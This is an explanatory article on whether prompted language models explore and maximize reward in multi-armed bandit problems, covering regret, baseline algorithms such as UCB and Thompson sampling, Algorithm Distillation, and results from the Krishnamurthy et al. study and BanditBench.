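# In-context exploration and reward maximization by prompted language models

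## What is tested when a language model is prompted to maximize reward?

In-context reinforcement learning occurs when a model gets better at a task by reading a record of its past actions and their rewards in its input, while its weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded actions more likely. Since about 2022, researchers have tested general-purpose language models on small decision problems described entirely in the prompt, to see whether the models try their options, learn which ones are rewarded, and go on to collect more reward.

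*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes in-context improvement from its supposed cause. In-context improvement is a rise in performance as information about the task accumulates in the context. The supposed cause is that a single pass through the network runs some reinforcement-learning algorithm on that context. Experimenters can measure the improvement directly, but the algorithm remains a hypothesis. Other mechanisms could produce the same improvement, such as recognizing which familiar task the new one resembles.

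The question matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Language models are first trained to predict text, and this training does not reward them for collecting points in a game. If a model with only this training pursues reward whenever a prompt asks it to, then training on prediction alone can produce a system that optimizes for something. That is relevant to whether such training could also produce a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own. However, these tests do not show that a model has formed its own objective, because the prompt supplies one.

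### The prompting loop

Nearly all the experiments share one procedure:

1. The experimenter's program writes a prompt that contains the task, the permitted actions and the history so far, which is empty at the start.
2. The model replies with an action.
3. The program reads the action out of the reply and passes it to the environment, usually a few lines of code with a random number generator, which returns a reward.
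4. The program adds the action and the reward to the history, writes a new prompt, and the cycle starts again.

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) provides a much-used version of the test. In its basic prompt, the model is in a room with five colored buttons. Each button gives a reward of 1 or 0, with a fixed probability that the model does not know and that may differ between buttons. The prompt gives the number of rounds and includes the instruction "Your goal is to maximize the total reward over the 10 time steps." A second message lists the earlier choices and rewards (blue button, reward 1; green button, reward 0) and asks for the next choice as a single color between two tags, so that a program can read it.

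The model carries nothing over from one call to the next, so any information about earlier rounds must be in the prompt. The form of this history therefore matters. A raw history lists every choice and reward in order, while a summarized history gives only the number of times the model pressed each button and the average reward, which the experimenter's program calculates beforehand. Experimenters can also let the model write a chain of thought before it answers, or change the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. At temperature zero the model always gives its most likely answer, so any exploration has to come from how it processes the history.

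One run of 100 rounds takes 100 calls to the model, and a single run is weak evidence because rewards are random. Krishnamurthy and colleagues sent about 200,000 queries to GPT-3.5 and about 50,000 to GPT-4, which was slower and more expensive. Even so, they could afford only 10 or 20 runs for most combinations of model and prompt.

### Bandit problems and regret

The button task is a bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, and the problem is like that of a gambler facing several machines that look alike but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a basic version in which a player has K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round, the player picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. Each arm has its own reward distribution, which stays the same across rounds. When rewards can only be 1 or 0, the problem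 is a Bernoulli bandit, and an arm's mean reward is its probability of giving a reward of 1.

The task is difficult because the player sees only the chosen button's reward, so a player who always presses blue never finds out whether green is better. Trying green to learn about it is exploration, pressing the button that looks best so far is exploitation, and each round can be used for only one of them. A doctor choosing between two treatments for a line of patients faces the same tradeoff, and medical trials were the theory's original application.

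Bandit problems leave out much of what makes real decisions hard. A choice in one round does not change the options in the next, so the player doesn't need to plan. This makes bandits useful for experiments, because a failure is hard to attribute to anything except poor exploration or poor use of what the player has seen.

Total reward is an awkward score, because some bandits pay more than others whatever the player does. Researchers therefore use regret, which compares the player with someone who knew the best arm from the start:

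Regret after T rounds = the sum, over all T rounds, of (mean of the best arm − mean of the arm chosen in that round)

The harder of the two bandits that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used has five arms. The best arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4, so each wrong choice loses 0.2 in expected reward. A player who picks at random is wrong four times in five and loses 0.16 per round on average, or 16 over 100 rounds. A player who never picks the best arm loses 20. These losses are calculated from the true means, which the experimenter knows and the model does not, so a lucky streak on a bad arm does not reduce them.

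How regret grows over time matters more than its size at any moment. Regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds if a player keeps making mistakes at a constant rate, and its growth slows if the player learns, though it never stops completely. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that even the best strategies have regret that grows at least with the logarithm of the number of rounds, as *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) recounts.

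### The algorithms that serve as yardsticks

Experimenters judge a language model against simple algorithms whose behavior on bandits they understand well.

**Greedy** tries each arm once and then always picks the arm with the highest average reward so far. Because it never explores on purpose, unlucky first samples can make it settle permanently on a worse arm. Suppose two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and a reward of 0 otherwise. The probability that the better arm's first sample is 0 and the worse arm's is 1 is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The better arm's average is then zero, while the worse arm's average stays above zero because it has already produced a 1, so Greedy never picks the better arm again. The true failure rate is higher than 0.16 because other openings can also end badly. For example, if both first samples are 0 and Greedy breaks ties at random, it stays with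 whichever arm produces a 1 first, which adds almost 0.10 to the failure rate.

Researchers call a run in which the best arm is never tried again after some point a suffix failure. More initial samples make these failures less common but do not eliminate them.

**Epsilon-Greedy** is a crude fix for this problem. It picks an arm at random with a small probability ε (epsilon) and otherwise does what Greedy would do. It always finds the better arm eventually, but if ε is constant, it never stops exploring. With the same two arms and ε set to 0.1, it keeps losing about 0.01 per round even after it is clear which arm is better. Auer and colleagues show that shrinking ε in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of the round, makes regret grow only logarithmically, but their method of setting the rate requires knowing in advance how far apart the arms' average rewards are.

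**UCB**, short for upper confidence bound, directs its exploration to the arms it knows least about. Auer and colleagues give each arm an index:

index = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of rounds played and n is the number of times the algorithm has tried this arm. In each round, UCB picks the arm with the highest index. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the algorithm tries the arm more often, but the slow growth of ln t ensures that UCB eventually tries a neglected arm again. Slivkins describes the principle as optimism under uncertainty, meaning that the algorithm treats every arm as if it were as good as the evidence still allows.

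**Thompson sampling** explores randomly, and explores more when the arms' means are more uncertain. For each arm, it keeps a probability distribution over the arm's possible means. With 1-or-0 rewards, this is a Beta distribution. In *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012), each arm starts at Beta(1, 1), which treats every mean between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A success adds one to the first parameter, and a failure adds one to the second. In each round, the algorithm draws one value at random from every arm's distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. An arm with little evidence has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets picked, while an arm with strong evidence that it is worse than another almost never does.

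A small example shows how the three main rules differ. After ten rounds, arm A has given a reward in 6 of 8 tries and arm B in 1 of 2.

| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes / tries | 6 / 8 | 1 / 2 |
| Average reward | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| UCB bonus, √(2 ln 10 / n) | 0.76 | 1.52 |
| UCB index | 1.51 | 2.02 |
| Beta distribution | Beta(7, 3) | Beta(2, 2) |
| Chance that Thompson sampling picks the arm | 0.76 | 0.24 |

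Greedy picks A. UCB picks B because two tries give little information about it. If B kept giving a reward about half the time, UCB would return to A after three or four more rounds. Thompson sampling picks A about three times in four. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran UCB with a smaller bonus, √(1/n), because it tends to work well in practice. With that bonus, the indices are 1.10 for A and 1.21 for B, so UCB still picks B.

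Unlike Epsilon-Greedy, Thompson sampling also avoids pointless exploration. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives an example with three arms, which the algorithm would pick with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It would not try the second arm because the evidence already rules it out, but it would sometimes try the third because that arm might be the best.

All of these rules need only two numbers per arm, the count of tries and the average reward (UCB also uses the round number, which is the sum of the counts). A summarized history therefore gives the language model the same information the algorithms use. With a raw history, the model also has to calculate the counts and averages.

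The mathematical guarantees for these algorithms concern long runs and are of little use at the scale of most language-model experiments. For two arms whose average rewards differ by 0.2, the bound that Auer and colleagues prove for UCB allows a regret of more than 180 after 100 rounds, but always picking the worse arm would lose only 20. Experimenters therefore simulate the algorithms on the same bandit and compare the results with the language model's. In 1,000 simulated 100-round runs of the five-arm problem, Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that Greedy never picked the best arm in the last 50 rounds in 48% of runs, compared with 2% for UCB and 1% for Thompson sampling.

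Reward alone can hide this difference. On an easier bandit from the same experiments, with four arms and a gap of 0.5, Greedy's median reward was slightly higher than that of UCB or Thompson sampling, because it gave up no reward to explore and was usually lucky enough to settle on the best arm. It still stopped choosing the best arm in 19% of runs. A language model that earns a high reward on a short, easy bandit may therefore be exploring no more than Greedy does.

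### Kinds of language model

The phrase "language model" covers systems with quite different training, and the difference decides what a result can show.

A base model has been trained only to predict text, mostly text that people wrote. A chat model is a base model that its developer has tuned to follow instructions and hold a conversation, commonly with some reinforcement learning on human judgments of its answers. A reasoning model has had further reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions and teaches the model to write a long chain of thought before it answers. A completion model is one used to continue a text it is given. Some completion models are base models and others have had further tuning, so readers cannot tell from the label alone how the model behind a result was trained.

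Only a base model can be used to test what behavior results from training on text prediction alone. When a chat or reasoning model pursues reward in a prompt, its developers may have trained it to do so, or at least to follow instructions such as "maximize the total reward". A base model has no such training. It generates a likely continuation of its prompt, so if the prompt records poor play, the model may well continue to play poorly.

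Much of the evidence, however, comes from tuned models. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested three chat models that are now old: the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) runs bandit tests on newer models, including Qwen3-32B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and OLMo-3.1-32B, and scores them on regret and on how many of the available arms they have tried by the ninth turn.

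### Models trained to learn from rewards in context

Researchers have separately trained models to have the ability that the prompting experiments test for. These models are transformers, the same type of neural network as a language model, but their training data consist of actions, observations and rewards. Their results are often cited alongside those of prompted language models, but they concern whether training can produce the ability, not whether a prompted language model has it.

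The best-known method is Algorithm Distillation, which Laskin, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022). They first ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on many separate tasks and saved each complete learning history, from early failures to later successes. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action in these histories from everything that came before. Because behavior improves over the course of each history, the transformer has to predict slightly better behavior than it has just seen in order to predict well. After training, they froze the weights and let the model act in new tasks, with its own actions and rewards filling the context.

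The model learned new tasks while its weights stayed fixed. In training on a ten-arm bandit, the reward was mostly under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time. The test favored even-numbered arms instead, and the model still did nearly as well as UCB, the algorithm it had imitated. In Dark Room, a 9-by-9 grid with an invisible goal, the model observed only its own position and had to find the goal through the reward. It found the goal and, over repeated attempts, learned to reach it reliably. A harder game with an invisible key and an invisible door had 6,561 possible tasks. The model had seen fewer than 2,000 of them in training, but it reached near-optimal scores on the rest too.

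Two comparisons in the same work show that the ability depended on the training data and the length of the context. Laskin and colleagues trained another transformer only on the play of experts that had finished learning, and it failed to explore or learn in most settings. Given a context of mediocre play, it stayed at roughly that level, whereas the model trained on learning histories improved until its play was close to optimal. A near-optimal learner emerged only when the context spanned two to four whole attempts at the task, enough to show progress from one attempt to the next.

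In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained the Decision-Pretrained Transformer on examples that pair a set of past interactions with the best action for that task. The researchers know the best action because they built the task. For example, the model is given 40 pulls of a five-arm bandit and must predict the best arm. No training example demonstrates exploration as such, yet on new bandits the model matched UCB and Thompson sampling over 500 rounds.

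With little evidence, a good predictor of the best arm has to spread its probability over several arms. If the model then acts by sampling from its prediction, it chooses each arm with about the probability that that arm is the best, which is Thompson sampling. Lee and colleagues prove this equivalence assuming the model has fitted its training distribution perfectly. A model that always took its top prediction instead of sampling would lose this source of exploration.

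Lee and colleagues also trained a Decision-Pretrained Transformer on bandits whose arms shared a hidden structure, using data from a version of Thompson sampling that ignored the structure. The trained model exploited the structure and had clearly lower regret than the algorithm that generated its data.

*Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (Ma, Zheng and Xiao, 2026) gives a similar account of Algorithm Distillation. It shows that an ideally trained model infers from the history which task it is probably facing and acts as the source algorithm would in that task. One test also shows how completely the learning depends on the context. In it, a model pulled a bandit's arms 50 times, went through meaningless steps with no reward, and then returned to the same bandit. If the model had a short context, it lost the early pulls and had to explore again.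 The paper's own design, which compresses old history into a compact memory, matched UCB's regret even when the interruption lasted 200 steps.

Training data for these methods is hard to produce. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) points out that Algorithm Distillation can require thousands of reinforcement-learning runs to generate its data. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer needs the best action for each training task, or at least the choices of an already trained agent.

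Both methods show that a transformer with frozen weights can explore and improve from rewards in its context, so the architecture is no obstacle. They leave open what prompting alone can draw out of a model, because their training data already contained the pursuit of reward, either as the record of an algorithm built to seek it or as a label marking the best action. Ordinary text contains nothing so systematic. Krishnamurthy and colleagues likewise note that success after special training does not show whether exploration appears in general-purpose language models with standard training. Their own experiments use such models without further training and change only the prompt and the temperature.

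## Do prompted models explore in simple bandit problems?

In the best-known study of this question, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) found that prompted models mostly do not explore effectively. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 play the button task under dozens of different prompts. In nearly every version, the models either abandoned the best button early or kept pressing all the buttons to the end. Only one combination of model and prompt avoided both failures. The test is still in use. For example, *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) evaluates its method on the same five-armed bandit.

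### Two bandits and 32 prompts

The study uses the two bandits introduced above. The hard one has five arms and a gap of 0.2, and the easy one has four arms and a gap of 0.5 (0.75 versus 0.25).

A player needs about 48 tries of each arm on the hard bandit, and about 6 on the easy one, for the gap between two arms to be twice its standard error. A run of 100 rounds allows only 20 tries per arm on average on the hard bandit, so even an ideal player often ends the run unsure which arm is best.

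The prompts differ in five ways, with two options for each:

| Part of the prompt | Basic version | Alternative | Why the alternative might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Pressing buttons | Choosing advertisements for website visitors | Recommendation systems often use bandit algorithms, so the model may draw on what it knows about them |
| Framing | Neutral | A hint that the task calls for exploration | It may also bring bandit algorithms into play |
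| History | Raw | Summarized | The model may make arithmetic errors or not realize that it should keep a tally |
| Answer | One arm | A probability for each arm, from which the program draws | The model may know good probabilities but be unable to choose at random |
| Reasoning | Answer only | Chain of thought | It improves results on many other tasks |

The prompts vary in five places, with two options in each, which makes 32 designs. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used two temperatures, 0 and 1, but only one for prompts that ask for probabilities, because drawing from those probabilities already adds randomness. This gives 48 configurations of prompt and temperature.

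GPT-4 often skipped the reasoning when only the opening instructions requested it, so the researchers added a variant that repeats the request at the end of the prompt. They call this reinforced chain of thought, and it brings the number of possible GPT-4 configurations to 72.

The researchers lacked the resources to test all of these equally well. They ran GPT-3.5 on all 48 of its configurations, 20 times each. They ran Llama 2 on 32 configurations, 10 times each, and only on the hard bandit. For GPT-4, they picked ten configurations and ran each 10 times on the hard bandit with buttons. They did only three runs per configuration on the easy bandit and in the advertising scenario. Nearly all runs lasted 100 rounds, though a few GPT-4 experiments lasted 200 or 500.

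### Why the study does not rely on reward

Total reward is mostly noise at this scale. On the hard bandit, always pressing the best button earns 60 points on average over 100 rounds, and never pressing it earns 40. Luck alone moves a single run's total by about 5 points in either direction. The algorithms also finish close together, with a median of about 51 points for UCB and 48 for Greedy. With ten runs of each, the standard error of the difference between their averages would be more than 2 points, so a gap of 3 could easily be chance.

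The median can also be misleading. With the basic prompt, GPT-4's median run earned about 53 points, more than UCB's, even though in half its runs the model never pressed the best button in the last 50 rounds. In some runs, GPT-4 found the best button early and pressed it almost every time, while in the others it hardly pressed it at all. A few lucky runs can therefore keep the median high, and 100 rounds are too few for the unlucky ones to lower it.

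Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore rely on three other statistics, which show up clearly in a small number of short runs:

- **SuffFailFreq(t)** is the share of runs in which the player never picks the best arm from round t to the end. The study reports it from the halfway point, T/2, where T is the number of rounds.
- **K × MinFrac** measures how evenly a player spreads its choices. MinFrac is the share of rounds that went to the least-chosen arm, averaged over the runs, and K is the number of arms. A value of 0 means that every run left some arm untouched, and 1 means that all arms got equal shares. If the least-chosen of five arms gets 5 rounds out of 100, the value is 5 × 0.05 = 0.25.
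- **GreedyFrac** is the share of rounds in which the player picks an arm with the highest average reward so far. Greedy scores 1 by definition.

A good player has few suffix failures and a K × MinFrac that falls over time, as it gives up on the worse arms. Both statistics are necessary because it is easy to do well on just one. Epsilon-Greedy has many suffix failures when ε is tiny. When ε is close to 1, it has almost none but hardly uses what it has learned. GreedyFrac describes a player's style and has no ideal value. On the hard bandit it is 0.62 for Thompson sampling and 0.76 for UCB, and both algorithms work well.

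A suffix failure in a short run only suggests that the player will keep ignoring the best arm, because a player that has ignored an arm for 50 rounds might choose it again in round 101. To check this, the researchers ran GPT-4 with the basic prompt 20 times for 500 rounds each. In more than 60% of these runs, the model chose the best arm only a few times and then stopped choosing it. Its reward over the 500 rounds was also well below that of UCB and Thompson sampling.

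### How the models failed

The table gives the results for GPT-4 on the hard bandit over 100 rounds, with ten runs per prompt and 1,000 per algorithm. The reward is the median, rescaled so that 0 is the expected result of never choosing the best arm and 1 is the expected result of always choosing it. The temperature is 0 unless the table gives another value.

| Player | Reward | SuffFailFreq(T/2) | K × MinFrac | GreedyFrac |
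|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| UCB | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Greedy | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Basic, temperature 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| Basic + probabilities | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Basic + chain of thought | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| Basic + summary | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
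| Basic + hint | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Hint + summary + chain of thought | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.93 |
| The same, temperature 1 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.88 |
| The same + probabilities | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Hint + summary + reinforced chain of thought | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best arm about as often as Greedy did, but unlike Greedy, it picked the arm with the highest average reward in only about half of the rounds. Records of single runs show that it stayed with one arm for long stretches. Many of its seemingly exploratory choices were therefore probably repeated selections of an arm that no longer had the highest average, which gave it no information about the arms it had neglected.

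The models may have struggled partly because they had trouble reading the history of choices and rewards. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often could not identify the arm with the highest average reward from a raw history, whereas the newer GPT-5-mini identified it without error.

A summary solves that problem but can make a model explore too little. Once the averages were in the prompt, GPT-4 chose the arm with the highest average in 99% of rounds and still had suffix failures in six out of ten runs. The effect was worse for GPT-3.5, whose suffix failures rose from 50% with the basic prompt to 85% with a summary. Greedy's rate was 48%, and a player who picked one arm at random and never switched would fail 80% of the time. Greedy tries every arm once, but GPT-3.5 left some arms untried in nearly every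 run.

Higher temperature did not reliably help either. With the basic prompt, it only cut GPT-4's suffix failures from five runs to four. The effect on GPT-3.5 was much larger. At temperature 1 with the basic prompt, GPT-3.5 had no suffix failures, but it spread its choices widely and earned no more reward than before.

With prompts that request probabilities, GPT-4 had the opposite problem. It never dropped the best arm, but it kept giving the worse arms a substantial share of the rounds. The K × MinFrac value of 0.49 means that even the least-chosen arm got about 10 rounds in 100, compared with fewer than 4 under UCB. Spreading the first 100 rounds evenly could still be a slow but sensible start, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran two such prompts for 200 rounds, 20 times each. K × MinFrac did not fall over those rounds, and the reward ended clearly below that of the algorithms. They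 call this a uniform-like failure.

The scenario also mattered. When the options were advertisements instead of buttons, asking GPT-4 for probabilities no longer led it to play them evenly. It chose the advertisement with the best results so far in every round, left at least one untried and had suffix failures in two of three runs. Three runs are very few, but GPT-3.5 behaved the same way over 20 runs with each of eight such prompts. Its scores were identical under all eight, so it probably made the same choices regardless of the rest of the prompt.

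Across the three models, the study tested 50 combinations of model and configuration on the hard bandit with buttons. Only five had suffix failures in fewer than 15% of runs, and four of those five kept spreading their choices too evenly. Llama 2 did worst, with suffix failures in at least half of its runs under every prompt.

GPT-4 looked much better on the easy bandit. With buttons, it had no suffix failures in any of its three-run tests, and with most prompts it earned about as much reward as the algorithms. It did this mostly by playing greedily, with GreedyFrac values of 0.93 or more for most prompts. Greedy play may also explain its success on SmartPlay, a benchmark from the same period, where it quickly settled on the better of two arms with a gap of 0.6.

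### The prompt that worked

The exception was GPT-4 at temperature zero with buttons, a hint, a summarized history and reinforced chain of thought. It had no suffix failures in its ten runs, spread its choices slightly more than Thompson sampling did and had the same median reward.

The additions to the basic prompt are small. In the prompt that Krishnamurthy and colleagues print, the hint is the opening words "You are a bandit algorithm". The summary also lists buttons that the model has never pressed, which a raw history leaves out. The request to think step by step appears twice, once in the instructions and once at the end.

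Repeating the request seems to have mattered, probably because GPT-4 often did not reason at all unless reminded. With an otherwise identical prompt that lacked the second request, three of ten runs had suffix failures, and GPT-4 chose the arm with the highest average in 93% of rounds instead of 69%.

But ten clean runs are weak evidence of success. A prompt that fails a quarter of the time would still produce ten clean runs about 6% of the time, and the researchers had tried several prompts, which raises the chance that one would look good by luck. So they tested the prompt again with 40 runs of 200 rounds each. They also ran an ablation to see what the summary contributed, replacing it with a raw history while keeping the hint and the reinforced chain of thought.

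| Player, 200 rounds | Reward | SuffFailFreq(T/2) | K × MinFrac | GreedyFrac |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| UCB | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Greedy | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 with summary | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 with raw history | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

GPT-4 with the summary again succeeded, with very few suffix failures. It switched between buttons often, much like Thompson sampling, and in almost every run the share of rounds spent on the best button rose slowly toward 1. With the raw history, GPT-4 played more like UCB, except in the runs where it abandoned the best button.

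The evidence for summarizing the history is weaker than it looks. Failure rates of 0.03 and 0.12 are about one and five runs out of 40. If both prompts were equally likely to fail, chance would split six failures at least this unevenly about one time in five. The raw-history prompt also had a higher median reward than the successful prompt, whose median was the lowest of the five players, below Greedy's. Medians are a poor guide here for the reasons given above, and exploring lowers reward early on. But calling the prompt successful still depends on how it would be expected to perform in longer runs, which the researchers did not carry out with this prompt.

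The ablation also does not show which other parts of the prompt are necessary. The researchers did not remove the hint while keeping the summary and the reinforced chain of thought. They did not report results for the successful prompt on the easy bandit or in the advertising scenario, so the evidence for its success comes from one bandit and one scenario. *Semantic Bandits*, which adapts the same prompt for newer models, found that changing only the names of the arms changes how much a model explores.

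Other evidence does suggest that processing the history helps. Krishnamurthy and colleagues report that *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the hard bandit with a different way of processing the history, importance weighting, which gives more weight to results from arms the player was unlikely to choose. Both models succeeded with it and failed without it.

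### Too greedy or too uniform?

The full runs show that the models fail, but not which decisions cause the failure. Krishnamurthy and colleagues thought the models might choose the best-looking arm too often or spread their choices too evenly. To distinguish between these explanations, they tested single decisions by GPT-3.5. They generated 50 histories of 30 rounds each on the hard bandit, gave each history to the model and recorded its next choice. They counted how often it picked an arm with the highest average reward and how often it picked one of the least-tried arms.

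The histories came from random play, UCB or Thompson sampling, and the source greatly affected how often even the algorithms explored. UCB picked a least-tried arm in 46% of cases when the history came from random play, but in only 9% when it came from UCB itself. UCB has usually explored its neglected arms already, so its own histories leave less need to do so again. The right rate of exploration can therefore depend on the history.

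Two of the four prompts gave fairly clear results. With only a summary added, GPT-3.5 chose the best-looking arm in 82% to 94% of cases and seemed too greedy. With only the hint added, it chose that arm in about 20% of cases, roughly the rate expected from random choice, and seemed to choose too uniformly.

The other two were the basic prompt and the basic prompt with chain of thought. The researchers judged both to be within the reasonable range set by UCB and Thompson sampling, although both fail in full runs. That judgment is somewhat generous. On histories from random play, GPT-3.5 with the basic prompt chose the best-looking arm in 34% of cases, compared with 60% for Thompson sampling and 84% for UCB. With chain of thought, it picked a least-tried arm less often than either algorithm on all three kinds of history.

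Even a sharper single-round comparison could miss failures that occur in a full run, where each choice determines what the model learns and can use in the next round. A slight tendency to stay with the current button may look harmless in round 30 of a history the model didn't produce, yet it can keep the model away from the best button permanently when it makes every choice itself. The single-round tests also used only GPT-3.5, so they cannot explain what GPT-4 did.

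### Two readings of one success

Krishnamurthy and colleagues offer two interpretations of their result. The favorable one is that the best models of the time could explore if the prompt was designed to elicit exploration. The program counted the presses and calculated the averages, but GPT-4 still had to explore by deciding when to retry a button whose reward was still uncertain. On this reading, most of the failures were due more to poor prompts than to limits in the model's ability.

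The unfavorable reading is that the models need a short summary of past results, which isn't available for many real decisions. Two numbers per arm are enough in a simple bandit. In a contextual bandit, however, the player also receives some information before each choice, such as which user is visiting a website, and the best arm depends on it. If there are many kinds of user, each combination of user and arm comes up only a few times, so averaging each one separately shortens the history very little. Someone would have to design a better summary, perhaps by fitting a statistical model outside the language model, and that person would then be doing much of the learning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that language models may need additional training to explore in complex tasks.

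Forty runs support the claim that GPT-4 could explore on this one bandit. The claim that it needed the summary has weaker support, because it rests mainly on the difference between one failure and five. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call outside summarization "essential" in the conference version of their paper but "important" in the version they posted in October 2024, which fits the numbers better.

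The study tested only chat models, so neither interpretation extends to base models. GPT-4's success could come as much from its tuning as from what it learned by predicting text.

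## How much depends on how the problem is written?

A bandit algorithm uses only counts, averages and the round number, so the arms' names and the wording of the task do not affect its choices. A language model reads the problem as text. Much of that text is irrelevant to which arm is best, but changing it can still determine how well the model plays. Researchers have tested changes to the record of past rewards, the instruction and the names of the arms.

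### What a summary does

When rewards can only be 1 or 0 and the arms stay the same, the order of past results carries no information, so a player needs only the count and average for each arm. *EVOLVE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a written form of the history as sufficient if the best possible player who sees only that form has, in the long run, the same average regret per round as the best player who sees the raw history.

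That definition concerns ideal players, who make no arithmetic errors. A summary also spares a language model from counting and averaging. Those counts and averages are everything a bandit algorithm has learned so far, so the program that writes the summary does part of the learning. The model still has to decide when to retry an arm that looks worse.

A program can take over most of that decision too. Nie and colleagues compared three forms of history:

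| Form of history | What the program calculates | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Nothing | Count, average, judge the uncertainty and choose |
| Summarized | Each arm's count and average | Judge the uncertainty and choose |
| UCB-style | Each arm's average and UCB's bonus for uncertainty | Add two numbers and pick the highest total |

They tested these on BanditBench, a set of tasks they built for this purpose. It includes 16 ordinary bandits, which have 5 or 20 arms, differences between arms that are easy or hard to detect, and rewards that are either 0 or 1, or follow a bell curve. The arms are either videos with two-letter codes or clothes with invented names such as "Supreme Sylvan Sandals". Two small Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro each played every task 30 times.

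Rewards are on different scales in different tasks, so Nie and colleagues report win rates. They compare each combination of model and method with every other combination on every task, and count a win only if its reward is significantly higher. A comparison with no significant difference counts as a win for neither, which keeps most win rates well below 50%.

| Win rate on ordinary bandits (%) | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
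|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | 7.6 | 10.5 | 27.7 | 45.5 |
| Summarized history | 10.5 | 5.3 | 34.8 | 60.0 |
| UCB-style history | 4.9 | 4.1 | 32.2 | 59.6 |

The UCB algorithm won 90.6% of its comparisons. Summaries helped both Gemini models, but the UCB-style numbers gave them no further gain on average. This is surprising, because a model could have matched UCB's choices exactly by adding the two numbers for each option and picking the highest total. Even Pro evidently used the numbers in some other way.

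The averages don't show the difference between small and large bandits. For Flash, replacing the raw history with UCB-style numbers lowered the win rate from 33.6% to 26.6% with 5 arms but raised it from 21.9% to 37.9% with 20. Pro's win rate rose in both cases.

A win rate depends on reward, which can be high by luck, so Nie and colleagues also measured how often each player picked the best arm in the bandits with 1-or-0 rewards. With a summary, Flash picked it in 9.3% of the first 100 rounds, compared with 32.7% for UCB. Picking at random would give 12.5% on average across the 5-arm and 20-arm tasks. After 1,000 rounds, UCB's share had risen to 65.0% and Flash's only to 10.7%. Flash had settled on a few arms early and learned almost nothing afterwards. Pro did better with either kind of help. The curve that Nie and colleagues fitted to its regret slowed almost as much as it would for a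 player who learns.

They also trained Flash to predict the choices that UCB had made in recorded runs. Its win rate on ordinary bandits rose to 65.6%, above Pro's with any prompt but still far below UCB's. This training is close to the Algorithm Distillation described earlier, and because it changes the model's weights, the result does not show what prompting can do. But the trained Flash used raw histories, which shows that a model of this size can make use of them. A version trained on condensed histories reached only 28.3%. Some of the skill carried over to harder problems. After training on easy 5-arm bandits, Flash won 48.4% of its comparisons on hard 20-arm ones, compared with 34.0% for the untrained model with a summary.

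Putting five recorded UCB runs in the prompt, without any training, raised Flash's win rate to as much as 50.2%. The same examples lowered Pro's win rate, perhaps because they disrupted its reasoning.

### When two numbers per arm are not enough

Summaries help less as the number of arms grows, because a summary makes past tries easier to read but does not reduce how many tries the player needs. When the gap is 0.2, each arm needs about 48 tries, so 20 arms need about 960 rounds, nearly all of a 1,000-round run.

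Summarizing past rounds is harder when the best choice depends on context. In two BanditBench tasks, the player recommends one of 10 or 30 movies to a new user in each round. The prompt gives the user's age, occupation and location, and five numbers that describe the user's taste. An average rating for each movie would be short, but it would omit which users liked the movie, and the player needs that information to work out how ratings depend on taste.

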